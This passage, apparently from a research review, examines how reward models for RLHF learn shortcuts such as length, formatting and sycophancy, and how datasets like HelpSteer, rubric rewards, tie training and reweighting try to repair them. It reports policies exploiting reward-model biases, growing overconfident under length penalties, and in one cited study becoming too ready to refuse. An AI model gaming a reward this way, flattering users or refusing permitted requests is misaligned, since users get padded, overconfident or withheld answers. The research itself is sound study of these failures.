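The other pattern is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured how probable a response was under one language model compared with nine others, then checked whether responses more typical of that model earned higher scores. The correlations were weak on average, around 0.1, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Two of the five started from Llama models and one from DeBERTa, so a bias toward a reward model's own family can't be the full explanation. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct might also be better, since the researchers didn't hold quality fixed. The evidence doesn't link this pattern to either source.

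Base models do influence reward models in other ways. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma and finds systematic differences in the values they reward. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same amount of preference data from the same source. Two developers who start from different base models could therefore use identical labels and definitions and still get reward models with different preferences.

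## Datasets that state what helpfulness consists of

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia had trained models on OpenAssistant's data. Most of the responses were helpful, but some were inaccurate, incoherent, oversimplified or too long, and the models did poorly at tasks such as summarising a text. In November 2023 the researchers released HelpSteer, a dataset that scores qualities like these separately.

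### Five scores for each response

The researchers collected 10,459 prompts, many of which included a long text to summarise, rewrite or answer questions about. An Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters generated four responses to each prompt. About 200 US-based annotators scored the responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, judging each response on its own. After quality checks, 37,120 scored responses remained.

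| Attribute | What the annotator judges |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful and helpful the response is overall |
| Correctness | Whether it is factual and covers everything the prompt asked for |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition |
| Complexity | Whether a child could follow the language or only an expert could |
| Verbosity | How long and detailed it is, given what the prompt calls for |

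Higher scores for correctness and coherence mean a better response, while scores for complexity and verbosity describe a response without rating its quality. A very long response scores 4 for verbosity whether its length comes from useful detail or from repetition.

In one of the guidelines' worked examples, the prompt is a request to summarize a paragraph about blue light in two sentences. According to the paragraph, doctors associate short-wavelength light with eye damage, and computer and television screens release more blue light than other electronics.

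| Response | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the paragraph's first sentence | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the risk to the eyes and explains why screens release more blue light | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Gives the risk to the eyes, "especially from prolonged exposure" to sources such as screens | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A preference label would record only that the copied sentence lost. The scores also show that it was perfectly clear and lost because of what it left out. But the example wrongly gives the third response a 4 for correctness. The guidelines reserve that score for responses without invented information, and this response adds a claim about prolonged exposure, which the paragraph never mentions. Annotators were therefore learning to rate correctness from an example that misses the kind of error the rating should catch.

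The guidelines define helpfulness circularly, as how useful and helpful the response is, and give the top score to a response "completely aligned with the spirit" of the prompt. Annotators still had to decide for themselves how much each of the other attributes should count.

The scores reflect their decisions. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. Together, the four attributes explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness), so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points.

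Annotators who had definitions appear to have rewarded accuracy and hardly cared about length, but this reading calls for caution. The definition of correctness includes completeness and whether the response attempted the task at all, so it overlaps with helpfulness. The same annotator also gave all five scores, and one overall impression may have shaped them, as Hosking and colleagues suspected had happened in their own experiment. In addition, no comparison group scored the responses without definitions.

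### Training on the scores

SteerLM is a training method that several of the same researchers had introduced earlier in 2023 as an alternative to RLHF. It has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the attribute scores of a response.
2. Use that model to score the responses in another collection of conversations.
3. Train a language model to imitate those responses, with the scores included in its input.
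4. Sample new responses from the trained model and use them for further training.

For a response y to a prompt x with scores a, the loss in step 3 is

loss = −log π(y | x, a)

The model imitates poor responses as well as good ones, but it learns which scores go with each kind. A developer can then request a combination of scores. When Wang and colleagues raised the requested verbosity, the average response grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. When they requested low complexity, the model described gravity as a force that pulls things together, and when they requested high complexity, it mentioned the curvature of spacetime.

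The researchers left out step 4, which had brought little benefit. They predicted the scores with a version of Llama 2 trained on the ratings from HelpSteer and OpenAssistant, then trained Llama 2 70B to imitate OpenAssistant's responses. For the main tests, they requested the maximum score on all five HelpSteer attributes, including verbosity.

### How strong is the comparison?

Wang and colleagues compared this model with others that started from Llama 2 70B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups on a scale of 1 to 10. TruthfulQA measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers in a set of true and false ones.

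| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |
| RLHF on HH-RLHF | 7.21 | 0.504 | 832 |
| DPO on OpenAssistant | 6.98 | 0.502 | 835 |
| DPO on HH-RLHF | 6.94 | 0.502 | 788 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (Meta's private data) | 6.86 | 0.528 | 1,351 |
| Imitation of OpenAssistant only | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |

SteerLM did best on both tests and used about a fifth of the compute that RLHF on HH-RLHF needed. But the data and the training method both changed, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference came from defining attributes and how much came from SteerLM.

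In an ablation, the researchers tested the HelpSteer attributes more directly by removing them and training again. With only OpenAssistant's attributes, SteerLM scored 6.9 on MT-Bench, no better than DPO on OpenAssistant. The HelpSteer attributes therefore seem to account for the improvement to 7.54. But they also raised the average response length from 825 to 1,193 characters. Without HelpSteer, the model had no verbosity attribute, so the researchers couldn't request maximum verbosity. GPT-4 tends to give longer responses higher scores, up to a point, which may explain part of the improvement.

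Length can't explain all of SteerLM's lead. Llama 2 70B Chat wrote longer answers and scored lower, and removing only the correctness attribute lowered SteerLM's score to 6.92 while the length barely changed. SteerLM also led on TruthfulQA, where the score doesn't depend on how much the model writes. Twelve volunteers preferred SteerLM's answers to those of the model trained with RLHF on HH-RLHF in 62.9% of comparisons, though SteerLM's answers were longer there too.

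The ablations may also be noisy. Removing correctness alone lowered the MT-Bench score about as much as removing all five attributes. When the researchers removed helpfulness, the TruthfulQA score rose from 0.561 to 0.575. They take this as a sign that training for helpfulness alone, as in ordinary RLHF, might reduce accuracy somewhat, but the difference is small.

None of these experiments demonstrates the length artefact that motivated the dataset. The models trained on open preference data wrote 30–38% more than the model that only imitated OpenAssistant, but SteerLM wrote nearly twice as much as that model. The researchers didn't test whether any of the extra text was useful.

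### Same attributes, better data

HelpSteer2, released in June 2024, kept HelpSteer's five attributes and nearly the same definitions but changed much of how the data was collected. Most prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Several models of different sizes and some human writers wrote the responses. At least three annotators scored each response, compared with one in HelpSteer, and each annotator scored both responses to a prompt in succession. The annotation company and the researchers discarded about half of the annotations.

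*HelpSteer2* reports a test of four datasets on RewardBench, with a reward model built on Llama 3 70B for each:

| Training data | Overall accuracy | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| OpenAssistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |

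The original HelpSteer produced the worst reward model of the four datasets, behind even HH-RLHF, which HelpSteer's creators had criticised for lacking attributes. Most of the deficit came from safety and reasoning. HH-RLHF's lead on safety is unsurprising because it has a separate set of labels for harmlessness. On hard chat, where the reward model has to tell a great response from a good one, HelpSteer scored five points higher than HH-RLHF and about the same as OpenAssistant.

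Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 scored about 20 points higher on hard chat than those trained on HelpSteer. Both datasets define the same attributes, so the definitions can't account for the difference. HelpSteer2's better responses, additional annotators and heavy filtering are more likely reasons, though nobody tested them separately.

The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, and the researchers infer that verbosity influenced annotators less. But responses in HelpSteer2 were also three times as long on average. A longer response often supplies something missing when most responses are terse, but extra length adds less when most are already detailed. Annotators could therefore have applied the same standard to both datasets and produced both correlations.

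The new guidelines did include an example in which the shorter response scores higher. A user asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The response "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same correct answer gets 3.

Annotators agreed less about some of the defined attributes than about helpfulness. In the final data, chance-corrected agreement was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, but 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. Part of this gap comes from filtering, since the researchers removed responses whose helpfulness scores differed by more than two points but didn't filter on the other attributes. Nearly all coherence scores were also high, which makes chance-corrected agreement harder to achieve.

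Five scores also have to become one number before a reward model can rank responses. For the Llama 3 reward model, the researchers searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench and arrived at

score = 0.65 · helpfulness + 0.8 · correctness + 0.45 · coherence + 0.55 · complexity − 0.4 · verbosity

With these weights, one extra point of verbosity cancels half a point of correctness. This trade-off is the one that best separated right from wrong responses in a benchmark, and the annotators never gave an opinion on it. The researchers used the same benchmark to report the model's accuracy. When they trained policies, they kept only the first three terms, which removed the penalty on verbosity.

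*HelpSteer2* argues that scoring verbosity separately lets a reward model distinguish it from quality. Separate scores make this easier but don't guarantee it. If annotators give longer responses higher helpfulness scores, a model that predicts those scores accurately will do the same, no matter how well it also predicts verbosity.

### A return to preferences

HelpSteer's annotators rated each response on its own, partly to save work. Rating four responses takes four judgements, while comparing every pair takes six, and the gap widens as responses are added. HelpSteer2 had two responses per prompt, so a comparison added one judgement. Annotators compared the two responses after scoring them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these comparisons, with the annotators' written reasons, in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

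Ratings missed small differences. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Preferences derived from the ratings also worked poorly for training Bradley–Terry reward models.

These annotators received a definition with an order of priority:

1. following the instructions in the prompt
2. correctness, which annotators should check online if unsure
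3. formatting that suits the response
4. clarity, including a penalty for unnecessary length

The guidelines told annotators to prefer responses that challenge a false premise and responses that express uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. Annotators couldn't declare a tie, so if two responses seemed equally good, they were to choose the shorter one. This last rule adds a small, deliberate preference for brevity to the labels.

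Even with these rules, agreement on the direction and strength of preferences was only moderate at first (0.489). It rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements per pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. Excluding pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. Much of the final agreement therefore comes from discarding conflicting judgements, some of which may have reflected real differences in what people want.

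The researchers then tested whether a reward model benefits from seeing the separate attributes. A model trained to predict all five scores reached 92.4% on RewardBench, and one trained only on helpfulness reached 93.0%, even though the first model's scores were combined using weights tuned on that benchmark. This shows that a reward model can do without the other attribute scores. It doesn't show that annotators can do without the definitions, because the annotators who gave the helpfulness scores had also rated the other attributes.

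Training a model to write a justification before naming the better response didn't help either. That model was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for one trained to name the better response directly. The researchers caution that the dataset was small and the justifications had no fixed structure.

The reasons are still informative about the annotators. A language model judged that 61% of them discussed correctness, 24% verbosity, 6% stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and well under 1% agreement with the user's views. Wang and colleagues credit their guidelines for keeping annotators focused on substance. That may be right, but annotators who know which reasons count have an incentive to give them. A person who trusted a response because it sounded confident might also sincerely write that it was more accurate.

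Not all policies trained on the new data became briefer. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct averaged 1,729 characters on MT-Bench before training. DPO on the preference labels shortened this to about 1,500. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, lengthened it to 2,200 when run against the team's best reward model, which had learned from the same preferences and from the helpfulness ratings. A rule in favour of the shorter response was therefore not enough to stop a policy from writing more. The researchers consider the extra text meaningful because the longer responses also did much better on a benchmark that adjusts for length.

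### Careful rules about length, and a reward model that ignores them

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 40,476 pairs covering general requests, science and engineering, programming, and 13 languages other than English. Annotators for the specialised subsets needed a relevant degree, work experience or language fluency. The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence.

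They also gave the series' clearest instructions on length. Verbosity should usually not affect the ranking directly, because good responses can be short or long. Irrelevant detail counts against coherence, and missing information counts against correctness. Length itself is used only to break ties, when the shorter response is preferred.

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English subsets and another on the multilingual subset. They evaluated the models on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct response with one that contains a deliberate error and varies the style of each.

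| Test | English reward model chose the correct response | Multilingual reward model chose the correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Correct one concise, incorrect one verbose | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Correct one concise, incorrect one verbose and formatted | 54.9% | 76.7% |

Lengthening the incorrect response lowered the English model's accuracy by nearly 25 points. Its annotators had detailed criteria, including instructions to check facts and, in most cases, disregard length, but the reward model still learned to rely on length.

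The labels are a likely source of the length shortcut. In all three English subsets, preferred responses were longer than the average response. In the programming subset, they averaged 2,285 characters, compared with 2,101 for all responses. Annotators may have followed their instructions perfectly, if longer responses were more often correct and complete. A reward model can learn to favor length from such labels even if no annotator rewarded length itself.

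The multilingual annotators worked from largely the same guidelines, but the reward model trained on their labels was much less sensitive to length. They also worked for a different employer, saw different prompts and responses, and labeled a smaller subset. The researchers didn't isolate which of these differences mattered.

The difference carried over to policies in at least one example, in which a user asked for a folk melody in a text-based musical notation. The policy trained against the multilingual reward model wrote a melody and two short paragraphs of explanation. The one trained against the English reward model added an introduction to the notation, a list of software and five tips for composing. On Arena Hard, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, the policy trained against the English reward model scored 87.0 and the one trained against the multilingual reward model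 scored 69.8. Such judges may score longer answers higher, as the English reward model does, so we can't tell from these scores which policy people would find more helpful.

### From five attributes to 329

Developers can also write the criteria first and have a language model apply them. *From Constitutions to Control*, published in September 2026, tests this on a much larger scale. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used 89 of the items in their experiments. A language model scores a response on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

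r(x, y) = w₁s₁(x, y) + w₂s₂(x, y) + … + w₈₉s₈₉(x, y)

Each s is the score on one item, and each w is that item's weight. To find starting weights, the researchers used three language models to rank responses according to the constitution, then fitted a separate set of weights to each model's rankings.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, despite the constitution's instruction against it, but near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The three models had the same written criteria, so they must have applied them differently.

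Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see the problem and correct it by hand. They replaced the fitted weight with a penalty, used the new reward to select responses, and trained each model to imitate the selected ones. To test the result, they had each model rate the same poem or mathematical solution after the user claimed to like it and after the user claimed to dislike it. The gap between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, which had not been part of the training. The researchers also tried a more general safeguard, a fit that doesn't allow negative weights for desirable behaviours or positive weights for undesirable ones.

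An ordinary reward model has no such weight to adjust. Detecting sycophancy in one takes a separate test, and Fein and colleagues had little success in removing it from the model's activations. The rubric avoids part of their difficulty by having the scoring model check whether the substance of a response changes when the user's opinion is deleted from the prompt. Agreement with a user who is right doesn't count as sycophancy if the model would have given the same answer anyway.

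A rubric can also keep a reward model from learning a bias. The researchers altered preference labels so that they increasingly favoured stereotypically male jobs for men and female jobs for women. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender, but none that recorded which gender benefited, so the weights could not directly encode the stereotype. By the same logic, a rubric without an item for length can't reward length directly, but it could do so indirectly if the model that scores the items gives longer responses higher marks for thoroughness.

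The evidence is limited because the researchers only selected the best of a fixed set of responses. Shortcuts do the most damage when a policy is trained to find new ways of raising the score, and the researchers did not train one.

### Which criteria, and whose?

No list of attributes is complete. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this about their first four attributes, and the HelpSteer3 guidelines define overall helpfulness to include "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet". That wording leaves room for requests nobody foresaw, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for not defining helpfulness, but it also lets annotators apply criteria the guidelines don't state. *From Constitutions to Control* warns that a policy may exploit whatever behaviour even a 329-item rubric omits.

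A criterion can also suit one use but not another. The instructions for HelpSteer3's programming annotators covered comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels chose the correct program in 54.8% of pairs on JudgeBench, which tests only correctness. A model trained only on science and engineering pairs chose correctly in 66.7%. But readable code may well be more helpful to someone maintaining software.

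Even when a dataset defines helpfulness, its ratings reflect the views of the people who apply the definition. All the annotators for HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 lived in the United States, and the researchers warn that people in other cultures may find different things helpful. HelpSteer3 drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, but 85% of those who judged its general requests were in the United States, Britain or Canada.

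Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts. *From Constitutions to Control* raised the weight on helpfulness and tested the trained models on requests where the more helpful response was less safe. All three models became more helpful and more harmful. The constitution includes both helpfulness and avoiding harm but doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other, and the paper leaves that choice to whoever builds the model.

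## Removing shortcuts after the data are collected

Nobody can ask HH-RLHF's 2022 crowdworkers why they made each choice, and relabelling hundreds of thousands of pairs under better guidelines would be expensive. Developers can still try to stop a model from learning shortcuts from existing labels. Some repairs address one known problem. For example, Movva and colleagues reversed votes that favoured harmful answers, and other researchers corrected for length, added counterfactual pairs or removed a direction from a reward model's activations. More general repairs change the training pairs, the weight given to each pair, or the reward model itself.

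### Adding ties

Tie training adds pairs of equally good responses and picks the winner of each pair at random. To use it on real data, developers need responses that really are equally good.

Liu and colleagues introduced a method called RRM in 2025. As Moya and colleagues describe it, RRM picks two responses written for other prompts and labels them a tie for the current one. If the prompt is "Why is winter colder than summer?", a long essay on mortgages and a short recipe for soup are equally useless. A reward model that scores the essay higher must be rewarding something other than an answer to the question, such as length or polish, and the developer doesn't have to know which.

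But the essay and the recipe may also differ in ways that matter. If only the essay is accurate, the tie discourages the reward model from rewarding either accuracy or length. Moya and colleagues' theory doesn't cover such ties, because it assumes that tied responses differ only in irrelevant features. The reward model could still learn to reward accuracy, but only in responses that address the prompt. It could learn the same rule for length, however, and keep rewarding longer responses whenever they are on topic.

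Selective Tie Learning, which Moya and colleagues published in October 2026, requires the developer to know the shortcut but needs fewer ties. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on the ordinary preference pairs.
2. Copy some of the winning responses and change only the irrelevant feature, for example by deleting emojis. Each original and its altered copy form a candidate tie.
3. Measure how far apart the trained model scores the two versions.
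4. Keep the ties with the largest gaps, and train a new model on these and the ordinary pairs.

The third step works because ties have no effect, on average, on a model that already scores both versions equally. When the scores differ by m points, training pushes them together with a strength of ½ tanh(m/2), the slope of the loss averaged over both possible coin tosses. The slope is zero when m is 0, 0.23 when m is 1, and 0.45 when m is 3, close to its maximum of 0.5.

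A version that needs more computation estimates each tie's influence, meaning how much adding it would reduce the model's overall reliance on the irrelevant features. Some ties increase that reliance, so the estimate accounts for the direction in which each tie pushes the model and how the rest of the model would adjust. In the experiments, the simple score gap worked about as well.

The researchers tested the method on a new version of their hotel task, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model they had used before. When the irrelevant details pointed to the worse hotel, the model trained without ties chose correctly 30.5% of the time. Adding 500 ties chosen at random from a pool of 2,000 raised this to 74.6%. Adding the 500 with the largest gaps instead raised it to 92.1%, and adding all 2,000 raised it to 95.3%.

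The second task used pairs of real responses, one safe and one unsafe, with blue diamond emojis inserted so that the safe response usually had more. When the researchers reversed this pattern, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties, 59.3% with 500 random ties, and 75.5% with the full pool. However, using the full pool lowered accuracy on pairs with the original pattern from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is expected because the emojis did help predict the winner in those pairs.

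Higher accuracy did not always mean that the shortcut was gone. As an alternative to training a new model in step 4, the researchers trained the first one further on all 2,000 hotel ties. Its accuracy on hotels whose irrelevant details carried no information rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the typical gap between its scores for two equally good hotels grew slightly, from about 5.2 points to 5.7. A new model trained on the same data had a typical gap of 0.7 points. Checking only accuracy would have suggested that both repairs reduced the shortcut.

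### Reweighting the pairs

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) kept the existing pairs and changed how much each one counts. They started from RM-Bench, the benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses. In its Easy comparisons, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one. In its Normal comparisons, the styles match, and in its Hard comparisons, the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted. A reward model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

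The method estimates how each training pair contributes to that difference. The researchers first train a reward model in the usual way. They then sample many slightly altered versions of its parameters that still fit the training data well, and record each version's loss on every training pair and on each part of RM-Bench. From these records they calculate

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the benchmark part, loss on the pair − average training loss)

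If the versions that fit a particular pair unusually well tend to do badly on Hard, giving that pair more weight should make the model worse on Hard. The researchers choose a target, here a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Hard, and solve for the weights that should move the model towards it:

weight of a pair = 1 + α · s

The number s is positive for pairs that help reach the target and negative for pairs that work against it, and α sets the strength of the correction. If a weight falls below zero, the researchers reverse the pair's label. They then train a new reward model on the reweighted data.

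They applied this to 74,508 pairs from the Skywork data and a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B. One version used a single target for all subjects, and another set separate targets for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety prompt. The figures are average accuracies over five runs:

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
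| Reweighted, single target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, target per subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With the single target, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the reward model relied much less on style. Accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, fell slightly, so the model did not get better at recognising correct responses. The gap disappeared in chat but stayed at 44 points in code.

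With the single target, accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for safety prompts that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights the method gives each training pair, and found 2,112 pairs in which a full answer had beaten a refusal less than half as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 across the dataset, and the method had reversed the labels of 27% of them. The pairs did reward length, but they also trained the reward model to prefer answering reasonable requests over refusing them, and reducing their weight weakened both preferences. When the researchers reset these weights to 1 and trained again, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on Hard remained.

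Although Patterning doesn't require a developer to name the shortcut as a feature, it does require a benchmark in which someone has already separated the shortcut from correctness, which is nearly the same requirement. The researchers also measured success on the same benchmark they had used to set the target. They used RewardBench 2 as a second check, but they had already consulted it when choosing the target and the strength of the correction.

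Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, though other reward models can share part of that computation. The single-target weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model.

### Changing the reward model

SteerRM, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2026, requires no retraining. It uses sparse autoencoders that others have already trained on the underlying language model to find the features that respond to Markdown formatting, then suppresses those features while the reward model computes a score. According to Wang and colleagues, its largest gain on Hard in the main configuration was 10.3 points, while the score on Easy fell by 5.5 points and the overall score rose by 1.6. Another reward model gained 13.2 points on Hard when SteerRM's developers used RM-Bench's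 own examples to find the features. The method requires knowing the shortcut in advance and having a suitable autoencoder.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the shortcut. Their version, CausalRM, takes the list of numbers from which a reward model would compute its score and splits the information in it into two parts, one for what determines the reward and one for everything else. Four pressures shape the split during training:

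- The score depends only on the first part, and has to predict the preference labels.
- A penalty discourages the first part from holding more information than it needs.
- A second predictor tries to guess the labels from the other part, while the rest of the model learns to make it fail.
- The two parts together have to be enough to reconstruct the original list of numbers, so the model can't simply discard information.

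Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on mathematics and dialogue. For dialogue, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF, then trained a policy against it. They report more accurate reward models, better policies, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy than with earlier methods.

However, the method relies only on the labels to determine what matters. If longer responses win more often, length helps predict the labels, so the third pressure pushes length out of the second part. The fourth requires the model to keep length somewhere, so it goes into the first part, which determines the reward. The penalty on the first part may counteract this, but length takes very little information to store. Because the labels are ambiguous, the first part can still contain length even though it is called causal.

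### A shorter answer, a worse answer

Removing one shortcut can lead a policy to rely on another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and tested for it with a simple length penalty.

Their policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. It answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored the answers. The researchers trained the policy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, in this case four. The reward was

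reward = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, a response lost eight points for every 100 tokens. The researchers trained with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each, for a total of twelve 600-step runs. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and on open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia answer, the policy also output an estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct.

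| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct on multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct on trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

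The penalty shortened responses as intended. At λ = 8, it also made the policy less accurate on open questions, more confident, and worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. None of this happened at λ = 0, so the penalty caused these changes, not reinforcement learning in general. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy switched from one shortcut to another. Reward models tend to penalise hedging, and hedging makes responses longer. A length penalty therefore adds to the incentive to drop caveats, while the reward for sounding confident remains.

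The experiment provides stronger evidence of the harm than of this explanation for it. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points at λ = 0 to 43 points at λ = 8. Only four of the 19 added points came from higher confidence. The other 15 came from lower accuracy, which a reward for sounding confident doesn't obviously explain. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the change, and they did not count refusals. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

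The penalty was strong relative to the problem, because training without it had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens. At λ = 4, responses were already slightly shorter than before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the limit of what four seeds could detect. The clear harm came from pushing length well below its starting point. The experiment also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

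Other evidence suggests that changing the length of responses can change other behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to other models and found that quality still declined late in training, this time because the policies became too ready to refuse. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They found that, controlling for model and prompt, responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A preference for short answers could therefore favour sycophancy, although the penalty did not measurably increase sycophancy in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

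### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses to see whether its scores still track length and whether it still picks the better response. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such check can establish that a repair worked, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

The reason is that the effect of a repair depends on the policy trained afterwards. The proof uses a simplified setting, in which the score is a weighted sum of features and each feature follows a bell curve across the starting policy's responses. Suppose the reward model gave c points per unit of length, and the repair removes them. After training with a KL penalty of strength β, the average confidence of the policy's responses then differs from what it would have been without the repair by

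−(c / β) · Cov(length, confidence)

The covariance describes how length and confidence vary together in the starting policy's responses. If short responses tend to sound more confident, making responses shorter also makes them more confident. The same formula holds for quality. Four starting policies can therefore turn the same repair into four different outcomes:

| In the starting policy's responses | Length and confidence are unrelated | Shorter responses sound more confident |
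|---|---|---|
| Shorter responses are better | Success: quality rises and confidence stays the same | Mixed success: quality rises, but so does confidence |
| Longer responses are better | Overcorrection: quality falls | Substitution: quality falls and confidence rises |

All four cases use the same test responses and the same two reward models, one from before the repair and one from after, so their results on the fixed test set are identical. Adding responses to the set or labelling more of their features doesn't help, because the missing information is about what a particular policy will write.

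Fixed tests are still useful despite the proof. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models of varying quality and a policy against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Such scores are a reasonable first filter, but they can't prove that a repair worked.

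Huang and colleagues' calibration nearly eliminates the correlation between length and score across a pooled set of responses, but it can still make a reward model worse at picking the best response. Lamparth and colleagues retested this calibration and Fein and colleagues' correction, which removes the length direction, by using corrected reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. According to a judge that adjusts for length, the calibration made the selections slightly worse for two of the five models. For one of those two, accuracy on school maths also fell, from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the length direction improved the selections for four models and made them worse for the fifth.

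### What an adequate test measures

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to certify success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Two of those five count because of the retest, and one of the two is a method that Fein and Lamparth had developed. Another twelve tested a policy's responses and found an improvement, but did not report whether other shortcuts had grown. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of a policy's responses. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policy was.

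An adequate test compares policies. Developers take one starting policy and optimise it against the original reward model and, separately, against the repaired one, using best-of-N selection or a short run of reinforcement learning. They then measure two things in the responses:

- correctness, or some other measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model
- several features that the repair did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy

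Lamparth and colleagues proved that this information is enough to distinguish the outcomes in the table if the list of irrelevant features is complete. They recommend repeating the test with a starting policy from a different model family, because the result can depend on the starting policy. Developers should also report the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the repair, since a change of scale alters the policy even if the rankings stay the same. If quality falls, developers can try a weaker repair. If that improves quality, the original repair was merely too strong. If no strength helps, the repair is probably removing something that made responses better.

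A good result covers only the features tested, and a policy could still exploit another one. Someone also has to decide which features are irrelevant and how to measure quality. An answer key is enough for trivia, but there is none for a reply to an anxious message or advice on a gift. Testing a repair on replies like these requires a standard of helpfulness, and the original labels may never have been based on one.
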